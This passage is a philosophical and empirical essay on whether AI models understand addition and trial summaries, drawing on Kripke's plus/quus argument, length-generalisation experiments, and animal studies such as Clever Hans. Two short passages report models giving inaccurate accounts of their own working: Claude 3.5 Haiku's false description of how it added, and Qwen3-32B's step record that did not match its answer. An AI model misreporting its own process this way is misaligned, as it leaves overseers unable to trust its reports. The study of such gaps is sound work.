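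They illustrate this with two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict how one speaker answers the other. Then it cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It manages small talk well enough, but when the other speaker sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks how building it went, the octopus can offer only vague praise because it has no idea what a coconut or a rope is. Later, when a bear chases that speaker, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help.

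Any current chatbot will offer advice about bears, which shows that a large enough body of text can make up for much of what Bender and Koller's octopus lacked. This doesn't refute their argument, because the octopus had only two people's messages, while the chatbot's training text contains a great deal about bears and sticks.

Keller and Eisenmann describe a test that gives evidence both for and against understanding. In a standard puzzle, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes that it contains chocolate. When a researcher made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, often failed to register that the person could now see the popcorn. Other researchers found that many such errors disappeared when they added a sentence or two explaining what a transparent bag implies, so the model's lack of experience with bags had mattered, but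 text could often make up for it.

Numbers, unlike physical objects such as coconuts, can be identified by their relations to each other alone. Given enough time, a learner could work out the value of every symbol from a complete record of true sums of whole numbers, from zero upwards, written in unknown symbols, without seeing anything else. Zero is the only number that leaves every other number unchanged when added to it. One is the only other number that isn't the sum of two numbers above zero. Two is one plus one, three is two plus one, and so on, until every symbol has its value.

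Even in arithmetic this doesn't always work. On a clock face, where 12 counts as zero, multiplying every hour by 5 turns 3 + 4 = 7 into 3 + 8 = 11, which is also true. Every other true clock sum stays true as well, so you couldn't tell from even a complete record of clock sums which symbol stands for one o'clock.

Bender and Koller counted arithmetic as part of the world outside language. In an appendix to their 2020 paper, they prompted GPT-2, a model from 2019, with "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they argued that the problem was beyond any model trained purely on text. GPT-3, which OpenAI also trained only to predict text, was adding two-digit numbers correctly the same year their paper came out. They could still reply that right answers don't show a grasp of meaning, and Block's table supports that reply.

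People also use numbers to count things. The logician Gottlob Frege held that arithmetic is more than a game only because it can be applied. Someone who could do every sum on paper but couldn't tell that three coconuts and four coconuts make seven would lack part of what most people mean by understanding addition. So contact with the world does matter for understanding numbers, but mainly through counting. A language model can read about people counting physical objects but can't handle the objects itself.

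The demand applies more widely to summaries, because a trial report is about patients, doses and blood sugar. But a summary has to be faithful to another text, and much of that depends on how claims relate to one another. Somebody who has never seen a blood clot can still tell that "within 90 days" limits a claim. It is harder to tell from the text alone whether a particular reader needs to know about that limit.

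### Features, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz accept that understanding means grasping connections, and they ask which connections a network's internal parts could make. They distinguish three tiers of understanding.

*Conceptual understanding* connects the different ways one thing can appear. An example is a feature, or pattern of internal activity, that Anthropic researchers found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to many descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, and to pictures of it. Its activity peaked only for that bridge, which suggests that it didn't stand for bridges or landmarks in general.

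A pattern inside a system can correlate with something without representing it. A program might be able to detect jet streams from the numbers in a climate model even if no variable in the model stands for a jet stream, and nobody would say the climate model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz therefore require the pattern to help cause the system's behaviour, in a way that explains why the system succeeds at its task. In one experiment that showed a causal effect, researchers held a language model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its normal maximum. When they asked the model about its physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

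That answer bears on another common requirement, that a concept can be misapplied. On one view, a state misrepresents when its function is to stand for one thing but something else activates it. Beckmann and Queloz argue that training can give a state such a function because it selects states for their effects.

*State-of-the-world understanding* connects features into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and keeps track of facts that change. Othello-GPT did this when it kept track of the board. *Principled understanding* comes when a network stops relying on stored cases and uses a compact procedure that produces all of them. Their main evidence is a small network that learned to do clock arithmetic. Applied to the two tasks, the tiers might look like this:

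| Tier | Addition | Trial report |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One feature for "7", "seven" and "sept" | One feature for "dulaglutide" and "the study drug" |
| State of the world | How many apples are left at this point in the story | Who took which dose, and for how long |
| Principled | A procedure that gives any sum | Why a 26-week result doesn't support a claim about two years |

A bare sum hardly involves the middle tier, because no facts change while someone adds 36 and 59. A summary depends heavily on this tier, because it is close to what van Dijk and Kintsch called a situation model. A model could therefore have a good procedure for addition but keep poor track of a trial, or the reverse.

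Beckmann and Queloz also claim that mechanisms from all tiers coexist in one model with much cruder ones, such as memorised text and shallow rules of thumb. They compare a model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary in expertise and mostly work alone. Researchers have found a part of one model that follows the logical form of an argument. But the model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples, "vegetations" and institutions than one about apples and fruit, because parts that respond to content outweigh the part that follows form.

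People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice and override them, and that people try to explain as much as possible with a few principles. Their reply is a little generous to people, since Benny kept his false rule for decimals even after extra lessons. Still, it complicates the study of models, because finding a good procedure for addition inside a network doesn't show that this procedure will determine the next answer. A model might therefore add with understanding on one occasion and without it on another.

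### A calculator, a child and a savant

A pocket calculator applies a general procedure to any numbers that fit on its display, rather than looking sums up. Searle still takes the adding machine as a clear case of something that understands nothing, and he thinks people say it "knows how" to add only because they extend their own purposes to their tools. On the view that computers merely simulate thought, even the calculator's calculation is only "as-if", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* puts it. On Hills's account, the calculator doesn't understand addition because it can't explain anything or adapt carrying to minutes and hours. It also fails Bender and Koller's requirement, since nothing connects its digits with things that people count.

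The calculator is a harder case under Beckmann and Queloz's tiers. At the top tier, they look for a compact procedure that gives the right answer for a whole class of inputs, and the calculator has one. They can still deny that it understands addition, because the tiers build on one another and the calculator has nothing like a concept of seven that covers "7", "seven" and seven coconuts. But if that is the reason, finding a perfect adding procedure in a language model wouldn't be enough either, because the model would also need the surrounding concepts.

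A child who has memorised every sum up to 10 + 10, and knows nothing else about addition, has Block's table in her head. She doesn't understand addition on Kvanvig's and Hills's accounts, and she has only the stored facts that principled understanding would replace. But she may know what three sweets are. If so, she meets Bender and Koller's demand, and Searle has no reason to doubt that she understands the words she recites. She then understands numerals better than the calculator does, though it can do far more sums.

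The accounts disagree most about the savant, who gives the sum of two long numbers at once but can't say how he got it or why it is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* contrasts views of understanding that focus on explanation with views that focus on manipulating representations. He does badly on the first kind of view and may do well on the second. Hills would say that he doesn't understand why the sum comes out as it does, though he might still understand *how* to add. If he can also estimate sums, reorder the numbers and reverse the addition, he seems to grasp many of the connections that Kvanvig requires. For Searle, the savant's failure to explain is no reason to doubt that he understands, since the savant has a human brain and knows what the numbers mean. Beckmann and Queloz would want to know whether his brain uses a compact procedure or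 an enormous memory.

Claude 3.5 Haiku is close to the opposite of the savant. It described using the school method for 36 + 59, which was false as an account of its own working but correct as an account of how to add. Hills requires an explanation of why the sum is right, not a report of how the person reached it. People are also often wrong about how they reached an answer. But Haiku could have copied a correct explanation from its training text, as a pupil might learn one by heart, so to show understanding it would still have to explain a new case.

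## What evidence could tell understanding from imitation?

A tester could check whether Claude 3.5 Haiku had merely copied its correct explanation of 36 + 59 by asking it to explain new sums. But Kripke, using addition as his example, argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that any finite set of correct answers fits more than one rule. If he was right, no number of successes would settle the question.

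### Plus and quus

Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57. (You have, of course, but everybody has some limit they have never passed.) Someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic tells you that you should have answered 5, because what you have always meant by "plus" is a function called *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

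Plus and quus both give 50 for 20 and 30. They agree on every sum you have ever done, so your past answers fit both equally well. They differ for 68 and 57, where plus gives 125 and quus gives 5.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic is asking what fact about you made "plus" stand for addition and not for quus. He agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, and he doesn't question your memory. Kripke thought the suggestion that you meant quus was wild, but if it is false, something about you should make it false.

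You could reply that you learned a general rule. To add x and y, you count out x marbles and y marbles, push the heaps together and count all the marbles. The sceptic then suggests that by "count" you always meant "quount", which agrees with counting for every heap you have counted so far. If you explain what you mean by "count", he can reinterpret that explanation too, and this can go on forever.

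A more promising reply appeals to dispositions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if somebody did. You would have answered 125 yesterday if anyone had asked you for 68 + 57, and perhaps having such dispositions is what it is to mean addition. This rules out the version of quus that differs from addition from 57 onwards. But some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to add them. The sceptic can propose a version of quus that differs from addition only for those numbers, and your dispositions can't rule it out.

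Kripke argued that nobody knows how you would answer very long sums if you had a longer life and a bigger brain, since such a brain might drive you mad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) traces the argument further. Simon Blackburn pointed out that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could break there without changing its nature, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. With a brain like that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't mean she has the potential to be world champion.

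Mistakes cause a different problem. The same encyclopedia gives the example of Smith, who never carries and so answers 28 for 19 + 19. If Smith means whatever she is disposed to answer, then 28 is correct and she is computing some other function without error. Most people would prefer to say that she is trying to add and doing it badly.

Kripke, in a solution he attributed to Wittgenstein, gave up looking for a fact about the individual that settles what she means. On his view, other speakers are entitled to say that she means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough and even her mistakes seem to come from the same procedure. Customers rely on this agreement when they ask a grocer for five apples. Blackburn objected that a community's dispositions are finite too, so the whole community could be following a rule that departs from addition at numbers nobody will ever reach.

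The argument that other rules also fit the answers applies to a mathematics teacher as much as to a language model, so it can't show that only one of them adds. Anyone who concludes from it that a model hasn't learned addition would have to conclude the same about herself.

### Addition beyond the training length

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, nevertheless use Kripke's argument to criticise the usual ways of testing language models. They think his community solution helps people more than models, because other speakers keep correcting a person, while a model under test faces only a fixed list of questions and answers. That is true of the test, but developers do retrain models when users complain about their answers.

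Their experiments don't depend on this point. They fine-tuned several open models on 50,000 sums with numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on longer numbers, counting an answer as right only if every digit was right. Some versions received extra help. "Number signals" added a code for each number's value to the ordinary tokens and trained the model to represent features such as carries. "Column labels" marked which digits line up.

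| Model and longest numbers in training | Help | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | None | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | Number signals | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | None | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Number signals | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Column labels | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
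| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | None | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | Number signals | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

Barman and colleagues describe all the models as nearly perfect up to the lengths they were trained on and say they collapsed beyond them. That fits Llama and Lucie well, but GPT-2 and another very small model were already doing poorly at the trained lengths, where they got only 30% and 36% right without help.

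Llama got almost no 17-digit sums right. If it had learned column addition, and its few errors at the trained lengths were slips spread evenly over the columns, it would have got well over 80% of them right. Whatever it had learned therefore depended on the lengths it was trained on.

Longer numbers also test whether the model can read them, so this doesn't quite show that it lacked a procedure for adding. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't fully separate reading from adding. The column labels contain no information about carrying, but they raised Qwen's score on the longest sums from 0% to 34.2%. Much of its difficulty may therefore have been in lining up the digits.

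The paper takes six remedies from earlier research. Two are number signals and column labels, and a third gives each number its own special token and produces the answer with a separate decoder. The researchers tried the other three on a simpler task, deciding whether every number in a list is positive. They put the rule in the prompt, trained a model on the intermediate steps, and changed how its attention layers weigh different positions. Many of the remedies extended the range, but none removed the collapse.

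The paper also tests abstraction and recursion, which its authors consider necessary for following a rule. Abstraction means replacing particular numbers with variables, and recursion means applying a procedure repeatedly to its own output. They used ten open models in all, the largest with 70 billion parameters, but they did not run every test on every model.

A test of abstraction showed a difference between two models that the usual test, solving problems directly, had hidden. In one example, the model read a story problem about Janet, who gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. It had to write the general formula, (a − b − c) × d, and then use its own formula to solve a matching problem about a laboratory that sells ceramic blanks. Across 214 such pairs, Qwen3-32B solved the second problem directly in 91.6% of cases and Qwen3-8B in 90.2%. When they had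 to use their own formulas, the scores were 86.9% and 72.0%.

Qwen3-32B's score with the formula fell to 43.5% when the problems used 13-digit quantities. But it solved only 36.4% of these problems directly, so the fall mostly reflects the difficulty of calculating with such large numbers and is weak evidence about abstraction.

To test recursion, the researchers gave models a rule for adding one column at a time and told them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. At five digits, only 24 of its 90 right answers came with a correct record of the steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote down a zero for every digit of the answer and then gave the correct total, 96,460, so it must have reached the total some other way. Not following the instructions is a real fault, but the model still added correctly.

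The experiments in this position paper give good evidence that particular models, trained in particular ways, did not learn addition in a form that carries over to longer numbers. But the authors describe the experiments as diagnostic and "intentionally narrow". All the models were small or medium-sized by current standards, and the Qwen models ran with their "thinking" mode switched off.

The link to Kripke is weaker. Barman and colleagues write that accuracy collapses "as the plus/quus problem predicts", but Kripke's argument doesn't imply a collapse. He claims only that past answers leave the next one open, which would be equally true of a model that went on adding correctly for a million digits. Barman and colleagues also say that extending the range with stronger aids or tools would be consistent with their argument, because such aids add structure that finite examples don't contain.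 If so, no result of this kind could count against the philosophical claim, and the collapse can't count for it either. Their own tests of abstraction and recursion are also finite, so they have the same limitation.

### How a test shifts belief

Testers don't need to rule out every rule that fits. They need to compare the explanations that somebody has reason to take seriously. Suppose there are two for a model's right answers. On hypothesis G, the model has a general procedure for adding. On hypothesis S, it has a shortcut that works only on familiar kinds of sums. A result shifts the odds between them by the ratio of its probabilities:

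odds of G to S after the result = odds before × P(result | G) / P(result | S)

The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and the tester starts by thinking that G and S are equally likely.

| Result | P(result given G) | P(result given S) | Ratio | Probability of G afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a test of familiar sums | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 51% |
| Passes a test of much longer sums | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 94% |
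| Fails a test of much longer sums | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 17% |

Passing the test of familiar sums barely raises the tester's confidence that the system understands arithmetic above 50%, because the shortcut would have passed too. Ten such passes would raise it only to 58% even if they were independent evidence. They aren't independent, because a shortcut that passes one test of familiar sums will almost certainly pass the next.

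The formula also shows why tests cannot refute Kripke's sceptic. The sceptic can always choose a function that differs from plus only on numbers nobody will test. Each result is then equally probable under both hypotheses, so the ratio is always 1. The only remaining reason to prefer plus is that it was more plausible before testing, for example because it is simpler. Kripke denied that simplicity could make you mean plus, but a tester can still rely on it to predict the next answer.

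In practice, it is hard to estimate how often a system could pass a test by using a shortcut. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes building systems that plainly lack the ability being tested and checking whether they produce the same outputs or reach the same score as the model. If a table of stored answers does as well as the model, the score gives almost no reason to favour understanding over imitation as the explanation.

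### What each test rules out

Testing a model on new items rules out stored answers. Testers can easily make up new sums, and for summaries they can use reports published after the model's training ended. But a shortcut may work on every new item of the same kind, as the rule about the position of stars and moons did. Longer items expose such shortcuts better, though they may also be harder to read.

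Testing a model on equivalent forms of a question can rule out a procedure that works for only one form. A model that can add should give the same answer to 36 + 59, 59 + 36 and "thirty-six plus fifty-nine", and a summariser should report the same finding when someone paraphrases the trial. The marking must also accept equivalent answers. On 190 short story problems, Barman and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B got 90.0% right when it gave a number but 64.7% when it gave a formula with letters. But they accepted a formula only if it matched the expected one exactly, so a correct formula written differently counted as wrong.

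Changing the rules of a task tests whether a model can separate the method from the facts it has practised. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, asked models to add in other number bases. Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8, and each column is worth nine times the one to its right, so you add as in base 10 but carry at nine. To add 36 and 58, you add 6 and 8 to get fourteen, which is one nine and five ones, so you write 5 and carry 1. Then 3 + 5 + 1 is nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. The answer is 105, whereas in base 10 it would be 94.

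Wu and colleagues gave four models of the time, including GPT-4, two-digit addition problems in bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16. To check that the models had understood the instruction, they also asked which number comes next in each base. Accuracy on the addition problems was much lower outside base 10, and for some models it fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. This suggests that accuracy depended on how often a base appeared in the training data. GPT-4 improved when given up to 16 worked examples, but its accuracy in bases 9, 11 and 16 remained substantially lower than in base 10.

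Even so, performance in base 10 and in the other bases tended to rise and fall together, both across models and as the sums got longer, which suggests that the models were not simply reciting and that some of the skill carried over. The researchers concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist. The models date from 2023, so their scores are out of date, but the test is easy to repeat and adapt. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) used it to test models as judges, which had to choose between a solution worked in base 9 and one worked in base 10 that falsely claimed to be in base 9.

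Changing the conditions of a task also exposes weak models of the physical world. Brodsky's *How smart is machine intelligence?* describes networks that gave good directions around New York until researchers added detours. A driver with a map in her head can go round a closed street, so the failure is evidence that the networks had no map they could use to find another route, though they may still have learned something about the city.

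The corresponding test for a trial report is to change the results. If a tester rewrites the dulaglutide report so that the placebo works better, a faithful summary must also change, but a model that writes what such reports usually conclude will still recommend the drug. Wu and colleagues found a related weakness when they asked models whether a conclusion followed from stated premises. The models did better when conclusions that followed were true in the real world and those that didn't follow were false, although only the premises should have mattered.

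Error analysis is the study of which wrong answers a model gives. If Smith answers 28 to 19 + 19, a tester can guess that she never carries and predict that she will give 75 for 38 + 47. If she does, the tester has learned more about her procedure from the first wrong answer than from a dozen right ones. Errors that follow no pattern suggest slips or a procedure nobody has thought of yet.

The remaining test is causal intervention. Researchers used it on Othello-GPT when they altered its internal board and its predicted moves changed to match. Such a result shows that the pattern researchers found affects the network's output. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn that a pattern can resemble a human concept even when it contributes little to what the network does. An intervention can also support predictions about sums nobody has tried.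 If one part of a network handles the carry in every column, disabling that part should cause carrying errors in sums of every length. Kripke's sceptic could reinterpret the mechanism too, but he would have to suppose that its behaviour changes at some point for no reason anyone can find.

### When a failure is not a lack of ability

A model may also fail any of these tests despite understanding the task. Students who know the material can panic and fail an exam, and others can pass by cheating, so psychologists distinguish *competence*, the underlying capacity, from *performance*, how well someone does on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply this distinction unevenly to language models, readily saying that a model succeeded without competence but seldom considering that it may have failed despite having it.

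In one of their grammar examples, a tester can ask a model which of two sentences is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and have it reply with 1 or 2. Or she can compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences. The model often looks better when the probabilities are compared, because the first test also requires it to answer a question *about* grammar. Van Duijn and colleagues make the same point about a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording.

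Comparisons with people are especially easy to get wrong. In one study, people outperformed language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

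A model can also fail to show an ability because it is given too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can process a text for more or fewer rounds before it answers. In one example, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars needs larger jars because something is too big, and the model has to identify what is too big. After a few rounds it favoured "jars", but after more rounds, without any retraining, it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

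These possibilities change the numbers a tester should use. In the invented example, a model with a general procedure failed the long sums only 20% of the time. Suppose awkward tokens and a ban on written working would make it fail 60% of the time. A failure now leaves the probability of G at 39% instead of 17%. A pass still raises it to 89%, because the shortcut would hardly ever pass. Passing a very demanding test can therefore be strong evidence of competence, even when failing it is only weak evidence of incompetence.

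Someone who believes an AI system understands a task can blame every failure on some obstacle. We can test that explanation by removing the suspected obstacle and seeing whether the ability appears, as the researcher who supplied the grammar examples did. In the base-9 test, worked examples made the task less unfamiliar but only narrowed the gap, which makes unfamiliarity a less convincing excuse. Wu and colleagues admit that base 9 may also be slightly harder in itself, since its sums have more digits on average. They suggest that people could do such sums given enough time, but they didn't test any people.

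There is also a limit to how much help a tester can give. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard "under ideal conditions", which raises Kripke's question about the bigger brain again, because somebody has to decide which conditions are ideal. Help is fair if the model still has to use the ability being tested, so a calculator isn't fair help in a test of arithmetic. Column labels are mostly fair in a test of carrying, but not in a test of lining up digits.

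Millière and Rathkopf also warn against assuming that only human methods can be general. A model that added by a general method no person uses would be competent at addition, unlike a table of stored sums, and it might add better than people do.

This conflicts with part of Kripke's solution. On his account, speakers credit someone with addition partly because her mistakes seem to come from the same procedure they use. A machine that adds by an unfamiliar method will probably make unfamiliar mistakes. If a grocer said that 68 and 57 made 5, his customers would reasonably doubt that he could add, because people who can add don't make that mistake. The same answer from a machine might come from a fault in reading one pair of numbers. A tester would have to try neighbouring sums to see how far the fault extends.

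## What do animals trained to count and add show?

Psychologists faced this problem with animals long before language models existed. An animal can be rewarded for right answers that it finds by a method no pupil would use, and its owner may never realise. The best-known case is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin.

### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, taught his horse Hans much as he would have taught a child, starting with a counting frame. Hans answered by tapping a front hoof. By 1904 he appeared to add, multiply, read, name the weekday of a date and pick out the wrong note in a chord. He also gave right answers to strangers when von Osten was away. A commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, watched Hans and found no tricks. One of its members, the psychologist Carl Stumpf, then began a longer investigation and put his colleague Oskar Pfungst in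 charge of the experiments.

In *Clever Hans* (1911), Pfungst describes testing the horse Hans on each kind of problem under two conditions, one in which the questioner knew the answer and one in which he didn't. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans had heard both. They then repeated the test with the answer known to them. Pfungst mixed the two conditions, so a tired or unsettled horse would have done badly in both.

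| Task | Right when the questioner knew | Right when he didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |

Hans's wrong answers weren't close. For seven balls he tapped nine, and later fourteen. He gave the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates, but his keeper, who was standing by, knew the weekdays for those four.

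Pfungst next tested whether Hans needed to see the questioner. Hans wore large blinders, but he strained so hard to look round them that Pfungst had to sort the 102 trials by whether he had seen the questioner. Hans got 89% right when he had and 6% when he certainly hadn't. Earlier trials with smaller blinders had been much less clear. In over a third of them, nobody could tell whether Hans had looked past the blinders, and he got 72% of those right. Counting those as trials without sight would suggest that he didn't need to see the questioner, as several observers concluded.

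Hans was watching for movements of the questioner's head. After asking a question, people bent forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up a little, and he stopped. Observers with stopwatches noted his reaction on average 0.45 seconds after the jerk, though von Osten's movements were so small that the observers often misjudged at first which came first, the jerk or the reaction. The stronger evidence came from a causal intervention on the questioner, since nobody could intervene on the horse's brain. Hans went wrong when the questioner held his head still, and the questioner could get any number he liked by making the movements on purpose.

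Von Osten was probably not cheating. He gave Hans bread and carrots for right answers, but his head came up when Hans reached the right number. Hans could therefore earn as many carrots by watching von Osten's head as by adding, and watching was easier. Watching gave correct answers as long as the man in front of Hans could do the sums.

Pfungst concluded that Hans could neither count nor calculate. This goes slightly beyond his tests, which show only that Hans didn't use any such ability after years of being rewarded for watching people. In 2009 Uller and Lewis reported that horses choose the greater of two small quantities, so Hans may have had some sense of number, though far short of arithmetic, that von Osten's lessons never required.

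### A chimpanzee and a parrot

Later experimenters took precautions against the kind of cues the horse had used. *Numerical Competence in a Chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes)* (Boysen and Berntson, 1989) describes the number training of Sheba, a chimpanzee who was nearly six. In the first weeks, the teacher wore mirrored sunglasses to stop Sheba from picking up cues from the teacher's face.

Sheba learned to match one, two or three gumdrops to a card with the same number of metal discs on it, and then to a card with the numeral. This took 1,800 trials. At first, other foods confused her, but eventually she could label a collection of batteries, spools and other junk that she had never seen before. She got 13 of 15 right in a test where the experimenter beside her couldn't see the objects and the one who laid them out couldn't see the cards.

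The researchers then hid up to four oranges in one or two of three places about two metres apart. Sheba walked round all three, came back to the start and picked a numeral for the total. Nobody had taught her to combine two groups, but she did better than chance from the first session. With one to four oranges, she was right in 75 of 89 trials, and guessing would have been right in about a quarter of them. When the experimenter sat behind her, out of sight, she was right in 28 of 38 trials.

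Next they replaced the oranges with numerals. If Sheba found a 1 in one place and a 3 in another, she had to choose 4. She was shown seven pairs of numerals and got six of them right on the first try. Someone guessing among four answers would do that well about once in 750 attempts. Her overall score was 81%.

Boysen and Berntson also looked for tricks that could produce this score. For instance, Sheba might have picked the number one above the larger of the two she had seen. That gives the right answer for 1 + 2 and 1 + 3, but it fails for 2 + 2 and whenever one of the numbers is zero. On the trials where it fails, she got 16 of 17 right.

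Sheba's sums never went above four, so she could have answered all the numeral problems from a memorised table of seven entries. The evidence against this comes from her first attempts, and there were only seven of them. Only six of the numeral trials hid the right answer from the experimenter sitting with her. The experiment is good evidence that Sheba could combine very small numbers without being taught to, but it provides little evidence about whether she had a procedure that would work for larger ones.

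Irene Pepperberg spent decades teaching a Grey parrot called Alex to answer questions in English. Pepperberg and Carey (2012), in *Grey Parrot Number Acquisition*, tested whether he could work out the meaning of a number word from its place in a list. Alex could already label groups of one to six objects and name the numerals 1 to 6. The researchers taught him to name the numerals 7 and 8 and to put them in order after 6. When he then saw groups of seven and eight objects, he labelled them correctly. He seems to have inferred that each number word means one more than the word before it, which many young children who can recite the number words haven't yet grasped.

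Alex could also say the total of two numerals aloud. He was a single bird with unusual training, but an unconscious nod is a less likely explanation for his answers than for Hans's, because a movement that cues a horse to stop tapping could hardly indicate which word a parrot should say.

### How monkeys add

In *Symbol addition by monkeys provides evidence for normalized quantity coding*, Livingstone, Pettine and colleagues (2014) used much larger numbers. Their rhesus monkeys had learned 26 symbols (ten digits and sixteen letters) that stood for 0 to 25 drops of a drink. A touchscreen then showed one symbol on one side and two on the other, and the monkey received the total number of drops represented on the side it touched.

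Twenty-six symbols make 325 pairs, and a monkey with years of practice could conceivably memorise the value of each pair. The researchers therefore used a second set of symbols, made by filling in squares on a small grid. The monkeys could combine these too, so they were not relying only on memorised pairs.

They weren't exact, even with single symbols. According to Vice, they chose an 8 over a 7 only about 60% of the time. With pairs, they made a more interesting mistake. They gave the larger number its full value but counted the smaller one at only about a third of its value, so that a pair was worth roughly

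a + b/3, where a is the larger number and b the smaller.

A monkey that adds only a third of the smaller number would value 8 and 6 at 8 + 2 = 10. It should therefore prefer a single 13, although the pair gives 14 drops. The Christian Science Monitor's *Monkeys can do math, say scientists* reports that the monkeys sometimes made this choice. A monkey that simply looked for the biggest symbol would make the same error, but it would also choose a 9 over 8 and 6, which a monkey that counted a third of the 6 would not. With more experience, the monkeys gave the smaller number more weight.

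Livingstone and colleagues concluded that the value of a symbol depends on what it appears with. A 9 counts in full beside a 4 but for only about 3 beside a 12. This is evidence against the idea that monkeys store amounts on a compressed scale, on which large numbers are bunched together. Adding compressed amounts would lead the monkeys to overestimate pairs, but they underestimated them.

Haseltine and Beran (2024), in *Maze runners*, found a similar bias towards large numerals. Four macaques steered a cursor through one of two arms of a maze and received food pellets according to the numerals they touched. All four did well when each arm held two numerals, but they had more trouble when one arm held a single large numeral, as in a choice between 5 and 3 + 3.

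*Basic Math in Monkeys and College Students* tested two monkeys on new sums and rewarded them whichever answer they picked, so that they couldn't learn the right choices from the rewards during the test. One monkey chose correctly 70% of the time and the other 75%, where guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy fell as the ratio between the two possible answers got closer to 1, as it did with familiar sums.

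So the monkeys can combine quantities, including ones that are new to them. They have something like the ability to estimate, which is one of the abilities that go with understanding 36 + 59 = 95, but none of these experiments gives any sign that they could find an exact total or say why it is right.

### Can honeybees add?

A honeybee has fewer than a million neurons, so evidence of arithmetic in bees would be much more surprising. In *Achieving arithmetic learning in honeybees and examining how individuals learn*, Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues (2019) describe teaching bees to add or subtract one. Each bee flew into a Y-shaped maze past a display of shapes, which were blue if she had to add one and yellow if she had to subtract one. She then chose between two more displays, with sugar water at the correct display and bitter quinine at the other. After 100 trials, the 14 bees chose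 correctly about 60 to 75% of the time in tests that started from three shapes, a starting number they hadn't met in training. They didn't all learn in the same way or at the same pace.

Such displays are problematic because other features change along with the number of shapes. Four squares usually have more total edge than two and spread over a wider area. They also create more alternations of light and dark, which vision scientists call a higher spatial frequency.

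*Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks* (MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues, 2021) tested whether bees rely on these cues. It used displays from an earlier experiment by Howard's group, in which bees learned to choose "more" or "less" and seemed to treat an empty display as less than one. Ten bees learned to prefer the display with more shapes, and ten learned to prefer the one with fewer. When shown new shapes, they chose correctly 71% of the time.

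The researchers then offered displays that each had two shapes but differed in edge length, spread and spatial frequency. Bees choosing by number should have had no preference, but the bees followed the other cues in about two thirds of their choices. In a last test, the researchers made the cues conflict with number, so that two shapes had more edge length than three. The bees still followed the cues in about 63% of their choices, and so chose the wrong number.

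MaBouDi and colleagues also built a network of nine artificial neurons that responded only to spatial frequency. It applied "more" and "less" to new shapes and to numbers outside its training range, and it placed an empty display at the bottom of the scale, as the bees did. So a system with no representation of number could pass several of the transfer tests that had seemed to show the bees had one. Those tests changed the shapes and numbers but kept the link between number and spatial frequency.

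This doesn't settle whether bees can add, because the experiment didn't include the task with blue and yellow shapes. If edge length also rose with number in that task, bees might solve it by looking for a display with slightly more or less edge than the first. A decisive test would need to include a display with the right number of shapes but the wrong amount of edge.

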